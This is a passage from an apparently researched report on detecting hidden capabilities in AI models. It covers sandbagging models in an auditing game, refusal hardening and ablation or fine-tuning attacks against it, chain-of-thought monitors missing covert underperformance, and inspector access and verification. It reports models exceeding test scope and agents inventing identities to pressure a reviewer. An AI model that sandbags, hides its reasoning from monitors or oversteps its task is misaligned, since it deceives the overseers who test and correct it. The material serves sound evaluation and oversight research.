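| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 |
| Oak, hacking | 28 | 41 | 64 |
| Baobab (benign), science | 55 | none | 65 |
| Baobab (benign), tic-tac-toe | 28 | none | 98 |
| Yew (benign), science | 26 | none | 35 |
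| Reference model, reasoning | 61 | none | 71 |

Cedar and Oak ended up above their password scores on every test where they had been underperforming. The researchers kept whichever saved version of each model scored highest on the test, which inflates the results a little, but not enough to explain gains as large as Cedar's 28 points on the hacking puzzles. One solved puzzle couldn't have taught Cedar to hack either, so it must already have had most of the skill.

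Training on a different test worked for Cedar but not for Oak. When the blue team trained Cedar on a science question, its score rose by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and by 41 points on tic-tac-toe. During the game, the team ran out of time to set up training on the hacking puzzles, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming instead. Oak's hacking score did not improve, so the team lowered its overall probability that Oak was underperforming from 93% to 49%, clearing a model it had correctly accused.

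The result for Oak is consistent with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that examples from outside the locked task recover little of the hidden ability. An inspector needs a correct answer to a question of the kind being tested, and the game's results suggest that one such answer may be enough.

Oak often wrote its commands in a form that the test software rejected, and the red team noted that a simpler remedy, more lenient software, might have removed the gap altogether.

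### Why training against refusal missed it

The blue team also trained the models on about 4,000 examples to answer harmful requests helpfully. Refusals soon fell almost to zero, but test scores did not rise for any model, and most scores fell. Attempts with other settings after the game did no better. Earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues, had restored hidden performance through training, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training material much closer to the tests.

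This training changes how a model responds to requests it would otherwise refuse. Cedar never refused the question about musical instruments but answered it incorrectly, so the training had no refusal to remove. The fall in refusals shows that the training worked as designed, but whatever caused the wrong answers remained.

The game did not include activation ablation, but the same reasoning applies to it. Counting trombones is harmless with or without a password, so there is little reason to expect the refusal direction to contain the signal that makes Cedar miscount. After ablation, the inspector would probably see no refusals, readable text and ordinary mistakes. Results were much the same for Carleo and colleagues' smallest code-writing model, which seems to have lacked the skill being tested. Such a null result rules out refusal as the explanation, but the model could still be sandbagging.

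A later finding complicates this argument. Taylor and colleagues examined Cedar and Oak with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can often interpret. Some of the features most active during the tests related to refusal, although neither model was refusing. Removing them might have changed the scores, but nobody tested this. These features would not have identified a sandbagging model, because the most active feature in the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B on these tests also concerned refusing an unethical request.

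Editing activations can undo underperformance if the inspector has the right direction. Tan and colleagues' single-layer edit targeting the underperformance itself restored the ability in 28 of the 33 runs that did not use circuit breaking, with a median recovery of 96%. The inspector also has to choose the layer carefully. If the edit comes too early, later layers add the signal back, and if it comes too late, the model has already computed its answer and stored it elsewhere in the activation.

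The blue team could not have found this direction for Cedar without the password. Some of Tan and colleagues' models, however, had learnt to underperform whenever the prompt looked like a test. An inspector might be able to estimate the direction in such a model without a password, by comparing test-like prompts with ordinary ones. It is unclear whether this would work on a model as large as Cedar.

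### Eliciting a capability and detecting concealment

The benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions from one demonstration, and the blue team continued to believe, with 90% confidence, that it was sandbagging on them. Yew gained 9 points on the same test after the game, one point more than Cedar had gained with its password. The reference model, which the team knew to be benign, gained 10 points on the reasoning puzzles. No threshold on the size of the gain would have cleanly separated the benign models from the sandbagging ones.

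The tic-tac-toe results were particularly misleading. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. In the first phase, Maple's score had risen from 5% to 48% when the blue team put a winning game in the prompt, which the team took as strong evidence of sandbagging. When a demonstration contains the answer to other questions in the test, a higher score doesn't show what the model knew beforehand.

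When a model is sandbagging, its gain from training may not show how much ability it was hiding. Training on a demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by 36 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Part of the difference is the ordinary benefit of a demonstration, since the unaltered Llama-3.3-70B also gained 6 points. Oak scored 41% with the password, compared with 56% for the original model, so the red team's training had probably also damaged some of its skill, which the demonstration may have repaired.

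After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak, and the result was again ambiguous. At best, the noise multiplied scores by 1.09 on average where the models underperformed and by 1.04 where they did not. In models that had simply been told to underperform, scores typically about doubled.

An inspector deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may not need to know whether anyone hid the capability. The score after training matters most, regardless of whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging or poor testing. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. Detection also matters when an inspector is checking a developer's honesty. A jump in the score after training would justify further questions, but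 on the evidence of Baobab and Yew it would not justify an accusation.

### How far the results extend

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. The latter might perform well whenever they appear to be in training and underperform again afterwards. The red team also did not use methods designed to resist fine-tuning, such as TAR, so the success of fine-tuning on one demonstration is weak evidence that it would work against a developer who does.

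The game may have been unrealistically hard in other ways. Taylor and Bloom note in their commentary in the *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* paper that the red team directly trained the models to underperform, so the models did not need to work out when or how to do it. A model that had to reason about this might reveal its underperformance in its chain of thought. The blue team was also short of time. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time, the team would probably have detected Oak's underperformance and cleared Yew, though Baobab would have remained difficult.

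A program could check the answers in all five tests. For open-ended work such as research, an inspector may have no correct demonstrations to train the model on, and training a reasoning model on another model's solutions could disrupt how it thinks. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model.

Both sandbagging models in the main game were based on Llama-3.3-70B, and only one blue team inspected them, so the results can't give a detection rate. The game would not be easy to repeat, because people who have learnt which models were sandbagging can't inspect them blind again. *AuditBench* addresses this by comparing auditing tools on a common set of models with known hidden behaviours.

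Other researchers have since reused the game's models. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, put 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging to Cedar, Oak, both sandbagging models from the trial game, and Willow, which the red team had not finished in time. One question was whether the model had been trained to underperform strategically on certain tests. The study also put the questions to ordinary models to measure false alarms. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI produced none, but Llama-3.1-8B, which the blue team had used as its trusted reference, produced false alarms on 6 of the 11.

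## Which version of a model inspectors receive

A company that hardens a model's refusal can keep the earlier version. It can also train a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not learnt to refuse. An inspector given either of these has no hardened refusal to get past, so hardening can hide a capability only from someone who has just the hardened version. In practice, which versions outside testers get depends mostly on what the company agrees to provide.

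### Testing with the filters off

Besides training a model to refuse, companies usually run separate filters, often called classifiers, that read conversations and block dangerous ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that, as a trusted testing partner, it can disable these filters to bring out a model's underlying capabilities, and that this is common practice in tests of the most advanced models.

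Switching off a filter doesn't change the model's weights. If the company has trained the model's refusal to resist ablation, the tester will still encounter it. AISI's account mentions disabled classifiers but not helpful-only models.

AISI used this arrangement to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI turned off the cyber classifiers and ran the model in a simulation. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a different count from AISI's work, 60 of 499 samples, which fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Both sets of figures measure what the model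 did without being asked, so they are weak evidence about abilities it refuses to show.

A later test measured ability more directly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took over part of a simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, completing the task shows that a model can do it under those conditions, whatever its refusal training. Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because a tester would first have to check whether it had refused any steps.

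According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards. A version with fewer safeguards is better for measuring ability because testers have less to get past. Inspectors should worry about the opposite case, in which a company gives them a more restricted model than the one it uses itself.

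### When refusals count towards the score

Refusal also complicates a company's own tests. In the system card, OpenAI scored Astra twice on several biology tests, once on the answers it gave and once with every refusal counted as correct. The last column shows the threshold OpenAI derived from human experts' performance.

| Test | As answered | Refusals counted as correct | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
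| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

Astra clears the virology threshold and misses the protocol threshold however its refusals are scored. On the tacit-knowledge test, which covers practical know-how that is hard to find in print, the result depends entirely on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 four-option questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 right answers. Astra refused or didn't fully answer the 16 questions that make up the difference.

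If Astra could only guess at those 16 questions, it would get about 4 right and score 70% overall, below the threshold. If it did as well on them as on the other 44, it would score about 86%, above the threshold. OpenAI chose the cautious reading and treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry. A tester with a helpful-only version could measure its performance on the 16 questions directly.

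Outside testers also had little time with Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and could read its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. At the highest reasoning effort, 50.6% of Astra's samples included a statement that it was being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyber runs.

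Even full access to the chain of thought may not reveal sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP and hide it, a monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged nearly all. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Testers therefore can't treat a readable chain of thought as a substitute for a less restricted version of the model.

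### Models with openly released weights

A government can ablate or fine-tune a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. But it gets only the version the developer chose to publish, and if the developer is foreign, the government may have no way to obtain an earlier one.

Governments already run such tests. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. AISI also found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in its internal evaluations in 2025.

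The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well testers elicited each model's capabilities. If a developer had hardened its model's refusal on cyber tasks, the model would have looked further behind than it was. Refusal was not much of an obstacle in this case. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software, but that trying again got past this.

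Refusal would probably be harder to remove by ablation in a hardened model. Hardened refusal could therefore mislead a government most when it tests openly released foreign models. The government could still fine-tune them, however, and fine-tuning made every open model that Hossain and colleagues tested highly harmful.

### What European law requires

The European Union comes closest to giving inspectors a right to a less restricted version. In July 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, according to the research centre CSET. The Commission says its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

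Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in assessing and reducing risk. They also agree to give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. A company without a helpful-only version could still have a version from before hardening, which would have fewer mitigations than the released one.

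Signatories to the Code must have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exemptions described in the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, which depends partly on whether the two perform comparably on benchmarks. Hardened refusal can lower a model's score on hazardous subjects, so a company could cite that low score to avoid the external test that might have exposed the hidden ability.

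Before release, signatories to the Code of Practice must submit a report on the model's risks that covers any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the report also states which version of the model the evaluators received, readers can judge how much weight to give a low score.

The Act itself is binding, even on companies that don't sign the Code. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model to check whether a company complies, if the company's documents don't settle that, or to investigate systemic risks. It may request access through an API (a connection for sending requests to the model) or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention versions with fewer safeguards, so the Commission would have to argue that its general power of access covers them.

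### Matching a model to its training history

An inspector with a right to the least restricted version still needs to confirm that the company has handed it over. Two reports on arms-control-style agreements consider how rival governments could check such claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes ways to confirm that a model evaluation is authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been peer reviewed, also covers whether a developer trained its models as it claims.

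Scher and Thiergart propose checking a model's identity by running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The chip could confirm that the weights being tested match those the company trained or deployed. One way is to compute a short fingerprint from all the weights, which changes if anyone alters even one.

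Requiring matching fingerprints would stop a company from deploying one model and submitting another for inspection. It would not expose hardened refusal if the company also deployed the hardened model, because the fingerprints would match. The inspector would also need to know what the company did to the model before deploying it.

Training records could show whether a company hardened its model. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, as it trains. If the company also keeps the data and code it used between checkpoints, an inspector can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training that followed and see whether the result matches the next. If the company recorded the hardening, the inspector could ask for the checkpoint from just before it. If it recorded ordinary training instead, repeating that training would produce weights that don't match the next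 checkpoint.

Inspectors would have to choose carefully which parts of training to repeat. If a company falsified the record of one of 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, an inspector who repeated 50 intervals at random would have a 5% chance of including the false one. Developers usually add safety training late, so repeating the last few intervals would probably work better. That would not help if the company had hardened the model throughout training, because no capable unhardened checkpoint would exist.

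Keeping track of a company's chips would not help much either. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. They propose, among other things, checking that a company's declared work accounts for all the computing its chips could have done. Hardening takes far less computing than that work. DeepRefusal took 45 minutes on one GPU. Even if a much larger model took a thousand times as long, hardening it would use only 750 chip-hours, compared with about 1.4 million for 1,000 chips running for two months. A company could easily hide 750 chip-hours within the check's margin of error.

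Interviews and whistleblower programmes may be a better source, since an engineer who has used an unhardened version can tell an inspector that it exists. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well people can lie. A few engineers could harden a model quickly, so fewer people might know about it than about a secret training run in a large data centre.

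The two reports give these estimates of how ready each method is:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environments | The tested model is the deployed one | Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state |
| Repeating parts of training | The training records are accurate | Needs computing facilities that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" |
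| Monitoring devices attached to chips | The chips did the work declared | Scher and Thiergart thought one design could be ready for existing chips in under two years; Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Interviews | Whether other versions exist | Baker and colleagues call them relatively simple and precedented, with unclear effectiveness |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether other versions exist | Baker and colleagues consider them ready to implement, with unclear effectiveness |

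Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they cover need years of research before they can be used. They add that physical access, such as letting inspectors into data centres, can often make up for missing technology. Both reports assume that states would try very hard to cheat. Weaker methods might be enough for a regulator dealing with a company in its own country, especially if the regulator can demand documents and question staff.

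### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons not to hand out unrestricted models. One is that they must protect every extra copy of the weights from theft. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can use them, partly because it believes the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance.

With a trusted execution environment, inspectors could test a model without taking a copy away. This works better for asking the model ordinary questions than for ablation or fine-tuning, because both sides must approve all the code that runs, and the developer could reject the tools an inspector would use against hardened refusal. Any agreement would need to settle in advance which interventions inspectors may use.

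Developers may also worry about what an unrestricted model could do during the tests. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with several models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

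AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It has since begun adding finer network controls and live monitoring. The incident supports testing unrestricted models in tightly sealed environments, but it doesn't show that outside testers should be denied them. A written biology test, for example, needs no internet connection, though its answers could still spread hazardous knowledge. An inspector could reduce that risk by having a program mark the answers and release only the scores. The program would also have to report signs of refusal or gibberish, since the inspector couldn't read the answers.

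Trade secrets are harder to protect, because training records contain a company's data and methods. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the records with technology that keeps them confidential, checking only the largest projects, and having whistleblowers report privately on a narrow set of matters. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a model and report only its conclusion, but they say this depends on the technology developing favourably.

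Developers can also gain from giving inspectors access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI reports that CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two previously unknown security flaws in it. CAISI combined them into an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder take over a user's session. OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and AISI are voluntary, so they depend on both sides benefiting in this way. A company that wanted to hide a capability would have less reason to agree.

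Baker and colleagues point to a remedy from nuclear inspections, where inspectors can presume that an uncooperative state is breaking the rules. An agreement on AI could likewise make it a violation to withhold a model's earlier checkpoints. To establish that violation, the inspector would have to prove that the checkpoints existed, but would not have to defeat the hardened refusal.

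## What a failed elicitation proves at each level of access

For hardened refusal to hide a dangerous capability from an inspector, four things have to be true:

1. Hardening makes ablation return a null result.
2. The capability stays intact.
3. The inspector cannot use a stronger method.
4. The inspector reads the null result as a sign that the capability is absent.

The inspector finds the capability if ablation or a stronger method works. If hardening destroyed the capability, there is none left to hide. An inspector who knows the test was inconclusive won't clear the model because of it.

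### Whether hardening defeats ablation

Hardening often defeats a single ablation, but repeated ablation is usually more successful. Muhamed and colleagues tested several defences on Llama-3-8B with adaptive ablation. In each round, they re-estimated the refusal direction with the earlier directions already removed, then removed the new one too. They also ran an automated tool that makes 200 attempts to edit refusal out of the weights, and counted the most successful attempt.

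Their own defence, DDO, changes a small number of neurons in a finished model so that harmful prompts trigger a large decoy signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An inspector who compares harmful with harmless prompts mostly finds and removes the decoy, so the model keeps refusing. RepBend, another defence in the comparison, reshapes the model's activations through training. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

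| Defence | One ablation | Best of eight rounds | Best of 200 weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 73 | 88.7 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 60 | 85.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 75 | 24.0 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 58 | 1.3 |
| DDO, version for repeated ablation | 0.1 | 65 | 22.7 |

The figures for eight rounds come from a single automatic judge and the others from three, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, every hardened model answered more than half of the prompts in at least one round. The ReFAT model stayed below 10% for six rounds, then rose to 60% in the seventh, so an inspector who stopped after six would have had a null result.

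That model's MT-Bench score also fell from 7.4 to 2.5 after the first ablation and was still only 3.5 in the seventh round. Some of its apparent resistance was therefore due to damage, and some of the answers it eventually gave may have been worthless. The circuit-broken model, by contrast, scored 7.1 when it reached 75% in the third round.

Collecting more prompts did not make ablation more effective against the simplest version of DDO. Ablation succeeded on 6 to 12% of requests whether Muhamed and colleagues estimated the direction from 32 prompts of each kind or from 1,024. But removing more directions at once raised the success rate from 4% with one direction to 79% with 32, about the same as for the undefended model.

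A defence that works on one model may also fail on another. Circuit breaking cut the success of a single ablation to zero on Yi-1.5-9B but left it at 65.0% on Gemma-2-9B and 77.6% on Qwen3-8B. Muhamed and colleagues tried only a few settings for each rival defence, so better tuning might have closed the gap. Their ReFAT model also refused far more harmless requests than Yu and colleagues had reported, so it may not be typical. The evidence supports the claim that hardening can defeat one ablation, but it is doubtful that hardening defeats a persistent inspector.

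### Whether the capability survives

The evidence that capability survives is strongest for circuit breaking, since Che and colleagues recovered nearly all of the biology knowledge they had suppressed with it. Survival is plausible but unmeasured for ReFAT and DeepRefusal. DDO probably erases little, since it leaves nearly all the original weights unchanged and lowered MMLU by between 1.3 and 3.4 points, depending on the version, but its designers did not test hazardous knowledge either. TAR hid biology knowledge well, but it reduced general ability by enough that an inspector would notice.

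Even if a hardened model still has a capability, its refusal blocks the developer's own staff as well as the inspector. A developer who wants to use the capability in secret must therefore keep another version of the model or build in something like a password. The inspector's main concern should be that the developer may be keeping a second version and showing the hardened model in its place.

### Whether the inspector can do more

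Muhamed and colleagues designed DDO to resist someone who has the released weights but does not fine-tune them and has no copy of the model from before the defence was applied. Those are fair assumptions about a person who downloads a model and runs a free tool on it. An inspector, however, may be allowed to fine-tune the model and may also get the earlier copy.

Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should have such access because a model should face harsher tests than its users are likely to devise, just as engineers design buildings to bear several times their expected load. Fine-tuning has been hard to block, so an evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune the model has a good chance of getting past hardened refusal. That permission depends on the developer or on the rules that bind the developer.

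Rules can also specify how inspectors should interpret a null result. Knowing how much evidence a null result provides helps in writing sensible rules.

### What a null result does to the odds

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that elicitation reveals a capability the model really has. Assume for now that elicitation never reports a capability that isn't there. After a null result, Bayes' rule gives:

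P(capability | null result) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If 100 of 200 models have the capability, p is 50%. With a detection rate of 85%, elicitation finds the capability in 85 of those 100 models and misses it in 15. The null results come from those 15 and the 100 models that lack the capability, so a model with a null result has the capability in 15 cases out of 115, or about 13%. With a detection rate of 60%, the figure is 40 out of 140, or about 29%. With a rate of 2%, it is 98 out of 198, or about 49%, so the inspector learns almost nothing from the test.

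The starting probability matters as much as the method:

| Detection rate | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2% | 13% | 57% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 2% | 10% | 49% | 90% |

An inspector who starts out 90% confident that a model has a capability, perhaps because a former employee described it, should still think the model more likely than not has it after a good method fails to elicit it.

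Several failed attempts are better evidence than one that a model lacks a capability, but by less than their number suggests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability, and two methods each detect 60% of capabilities. One null result lowers that chance to 29%. If the methods fail independently, together they miss 16% of capabilities, and a second null result lowers the chance to 14%. If the second method fails whenever the first does, the chance stays at 29%.

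Elicitation methods tend to fail together. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 models and analysed how much biology knowledge each attack recovered. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation, and similar attacks tended to have similar results. Five failed prompt attacks may therefore provide little more evidence than one. An inspector learns more by trying different kinds of attack, such as a prompt attack, an ablation and a fine-tuning run.

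### Success rates and detection rates

The detection rate in the formula is the share of capable models in which a whole inspection would reveal the capability. The percentages in the ablation table (85%, 60% and a few in the low single figures) are not detection rates, because each is the share of prompts that one model answered. The detection rate can be much higher or much lower.

If ablation gets a model to answer just 2% of hazardous questions and the inspector asks 200, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, assuming the questions are independent. One correct, detailed answer might be enough to show that the model has the capability. In practice the questions are not independent, and the few answers may all be to the mildest requests, or may be responses that the automatic judge misgraded. A model might also answer 85% of the questions with fluent nonsense,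 as in the jailbreak tax experiments, which would produce a high attack success rate but tell the inspector nothing about the capability.

Few studies have measured anything like a detection rate per model. Tan and colleagues came close when they unlocked 12 of 15 models that had only a password lock and none of the 15 with circuit breaking added. If these results are treated as detection rates of 80% and zero, a failed elicitation would lower an even chance that a model has a hidden capability to 17% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second. An inspector without the password would do worse on the models with only a lock.

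In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, fine-tuning worked on both sandbagging models. Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence of reliability, because a method that works on only 22% of models would do as well about one time in twenty. The assumption of no false positives is also generous, since the benign models improved too. A better estimate would need many models, some with the capability and some without, with one team hardening them and another inspecting them.

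### Four levels of access

How far hardening lowers the detection rate depends on what the inspector may do to the model.

| Access | What hardening can block | What a null result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Direct questions and many known prompt attacks | The model did not provide this help when asked in these ways |
| Reading and changing activations | A single ablation, and sometimes several rounds | If the model now gives readable wrong answers, refusal is probably not the reason. If it still refuses or writes gibberish, the test is uninformative |
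| Editing and fine-tuning weights | Some weight edits, and short or poorly matched training runs | Fairly strong evidence of absence, if the training used correct examples of the same task, was repeated with varied settings and left general ability intact |
| An earlier checkpoint with training records | Nothing, if the checkpoint is genuine and predates the hardening | Strong evidence that the capability was absent at that stage, provided that ordinary elicitation also failed |

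An inspector who can only query a model learns that it can do at least as much harm as its worst answer shows, but not how much more it could do. Che and colleagues point out that there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the universe, so nobody can try them all. The developer also controls what answers the queries. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise a test from its prompts or network address and falsify the results.

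With access to activations, the inspector can check whether refusal is the obstacle. This access is less useful for telling whether a model that gives wrong answers is holding back. Niyigaba and colleagues note that probes for sandbagging and deception perform differently from one model to another and generalise poorly across kinds of deception. So if a probe that worked on a laboratory model detects nothing in a new one, the inspector can't conclude that the new model isn't holding back.

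When an inspector has the model's weights, how much a failed elicitation proves depends on the quality of the attempt. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers remove possible sandbagging by training the model on the same kind of task as the test. An inspector could require this before accepting a low score. It would also help to show that the same procedure works on a comparable model with a known hidden skill, because otherwise a null result might only mean that the inspector trained the model badly.

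An inspector can avoid the hardening by testing an earlier checkpoint. But developers keep adding skills late in training, so a checkpoint from too early may lack a capability that the finished model has. The most useful checkpoint comes from just before the hardening, and the inspector needs records to identify it. Scher and Thiergart think data centres could start keeping such records within a year. The checkpoint might also refuse or underperform for other reasons, so the inspector would still have to try ablation and fine-tuning on it.

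### Scoring refusal as "capability unknown"

Persistent refusal is a poor way to hide a capability because the inspector can see the refusal. An agreement could therefore allow three results instead of a simple test's two: the model showed the capability, it tried and failed, or the capability is unknown. A model that still refuses after elicitation would be classed as unknown, so hardening would no longer produce a clean result. The developer would then have to supply a version without the hardening or accept the same restrictions as if the capability were present.

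An inspector could also score a test twice, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals first as wrong and then as right. If both scores fall below the danger threshold, a few refusals don't change the conclusion.

Under the rule, the inspector does not have to prove that anyone hardened the model. This is an advantage because some models, such as Gemma-4-31B, resist ablation without any known hardening. The developer of such a model might have no version that differs only in refusing less, and would then need to train a helpful-only version or let the inspector fine-tune the released model.

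Most developers could comply easily. A DDO run takes about two minutes on one GPU and starts from a finished model, so a developer who uses it had a complete unhardened version just before the run. A company that hosts a model somebody else hardened would find it harder to comply, since it may never have had the earlier weights. Then the original developer would have to comply instead, or the inspector would need permission to fine-tune.

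An "unknown" result should also prompt a response. Baker and colleagues describe responses to ambiguous evidence that escalate from requests for clarification to focused investigations and more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, they could include a pause in the developer's computing or a partial penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a party from spreading one serious violation across many ambiguous ones. For a model that refuses biology questions, the proportionate first step would normally be to request the earlier checkpoint, not to shut down a data centre.

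### Where the rule runs out

A rule written only for refusals would miss a model that produces gibberish when questions get close to a sensitive subject. Inspectors can also count incoherent answers as "unknown", as long as the test requires written answers and somebody reads them. But a developer who expected this could train the model to give readable wrong answers or to claim that it doesn't know.

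Those answers look the same as ignorance, and the rule offers no good way to handle them. If inspectors counted every wrong answer as "unknown", no weak model could pass. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* proposes testing the same ability in varied settings, such as formal business and casual conversation, with more and less obvious signs of monitoring. A model that underperforms only when it seems to be monitored reveals that it is holding back, and one that underperforms everywhere is less useful to its owner. That loss of usefulness is a weak deterrent for a narrow hazardous subject, because few paying customers would notice that a model had become bad at designing pathogens. Training on correct examples is more promising, though in the auditing game it was tested only on models that were not built to resist it.

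The rule also assumes that the inspector has the right model. Baker and colleagues treat confirming that a model is the one the developer declared as a separate step from testing it. They argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the part where detection is least likely. Suppose the inspector's elicitation would reveal the capability 85% of the time in the real model, but one in five developers with something to hide would hand over a harmless substitute. The detection rate falls to 0.8 × 0.85 = 68%. If the inspector initially thought there was a 50% chance that the developer's real model had the capability, a null result would lower that to 24%, compared with 13% if no developer substituted models. Beyond a certain point, improving elicitation helps less than improving proof of the model's identity.

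The duty to supply an unhardened version makes it more tempting for the developer to substitute an old, weak model for the real pre-hardening checkpoint. An inspector could start by comparing the supplied and released versions on ordinary tasks. If the supplied version is much worse, it is probably not the one from just before the hardening.

### Recognising hardening

Refusal that survives ablation is the most obvious sign of hardening, but ordinary training can produce it too. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that the strength of the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model depended on how the refusals in its training data began. If every refusal starts with the same word, each example pushes the model's activations in much the same direction, and a single ablation can undo most of the effect. When the openings vary, the examples push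 in more directions, and more of the refusal survives ablation.

Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank, a count of directions that gives little weight to the weak ones. For the first words of the refusals, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if all the refusals start with the same token and 10 if they are split equally among ten tokens. This describes the training examples, and the resulting activations may be spread differently. But in the OLMo model, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank in the activations, and ablation had less effect. A developer who asked its writers for less repetitive refusals might therefore make a model more resistant to ablation without meaning to. The evidence comes from one small model, so it is unclear how often this happens.

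The weights also contain traces of the defense. In the standard form of DDO, each altered neuron has two sets of incoming weights whose sizes differ by a factor of roughly three to six, so it stands out among about 12,000 others in its layer. Muhamed and colleagues add that a developer could remove this trace without much change to how the neuron works, though all the models they tested still had it. Searching for neurons that match the estimated refusal direction worked less well, because the decoy had corrupted the estimate. When they switched off the most suspicious neurons and ablated again, the success rate reached at most 17%, compared with 80% for the undefended model.

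An inspector who has the earlier version could compare the two sets of weights. With DDO, only a few neurons would differ. Methods such as ReFAT adjust weights throughout the model, as most further training does, so the inspector could tell that the model had changed but not why. Training records would be a more reliable way to find out the reason.

### Why hardening does not show bad faith

Even confirmed hardening reveals little about the developer's intentions. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 publicly available models with altered safety training and tens of millions of combined downloads. Developers about to publish weights and platforms that redistribute them therefore have good reason to make such alterations harder. Companies that keep their weights private have reason to as well, since Labunets lists theft and compromised insiders among the ways attackers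 can obtain weights.

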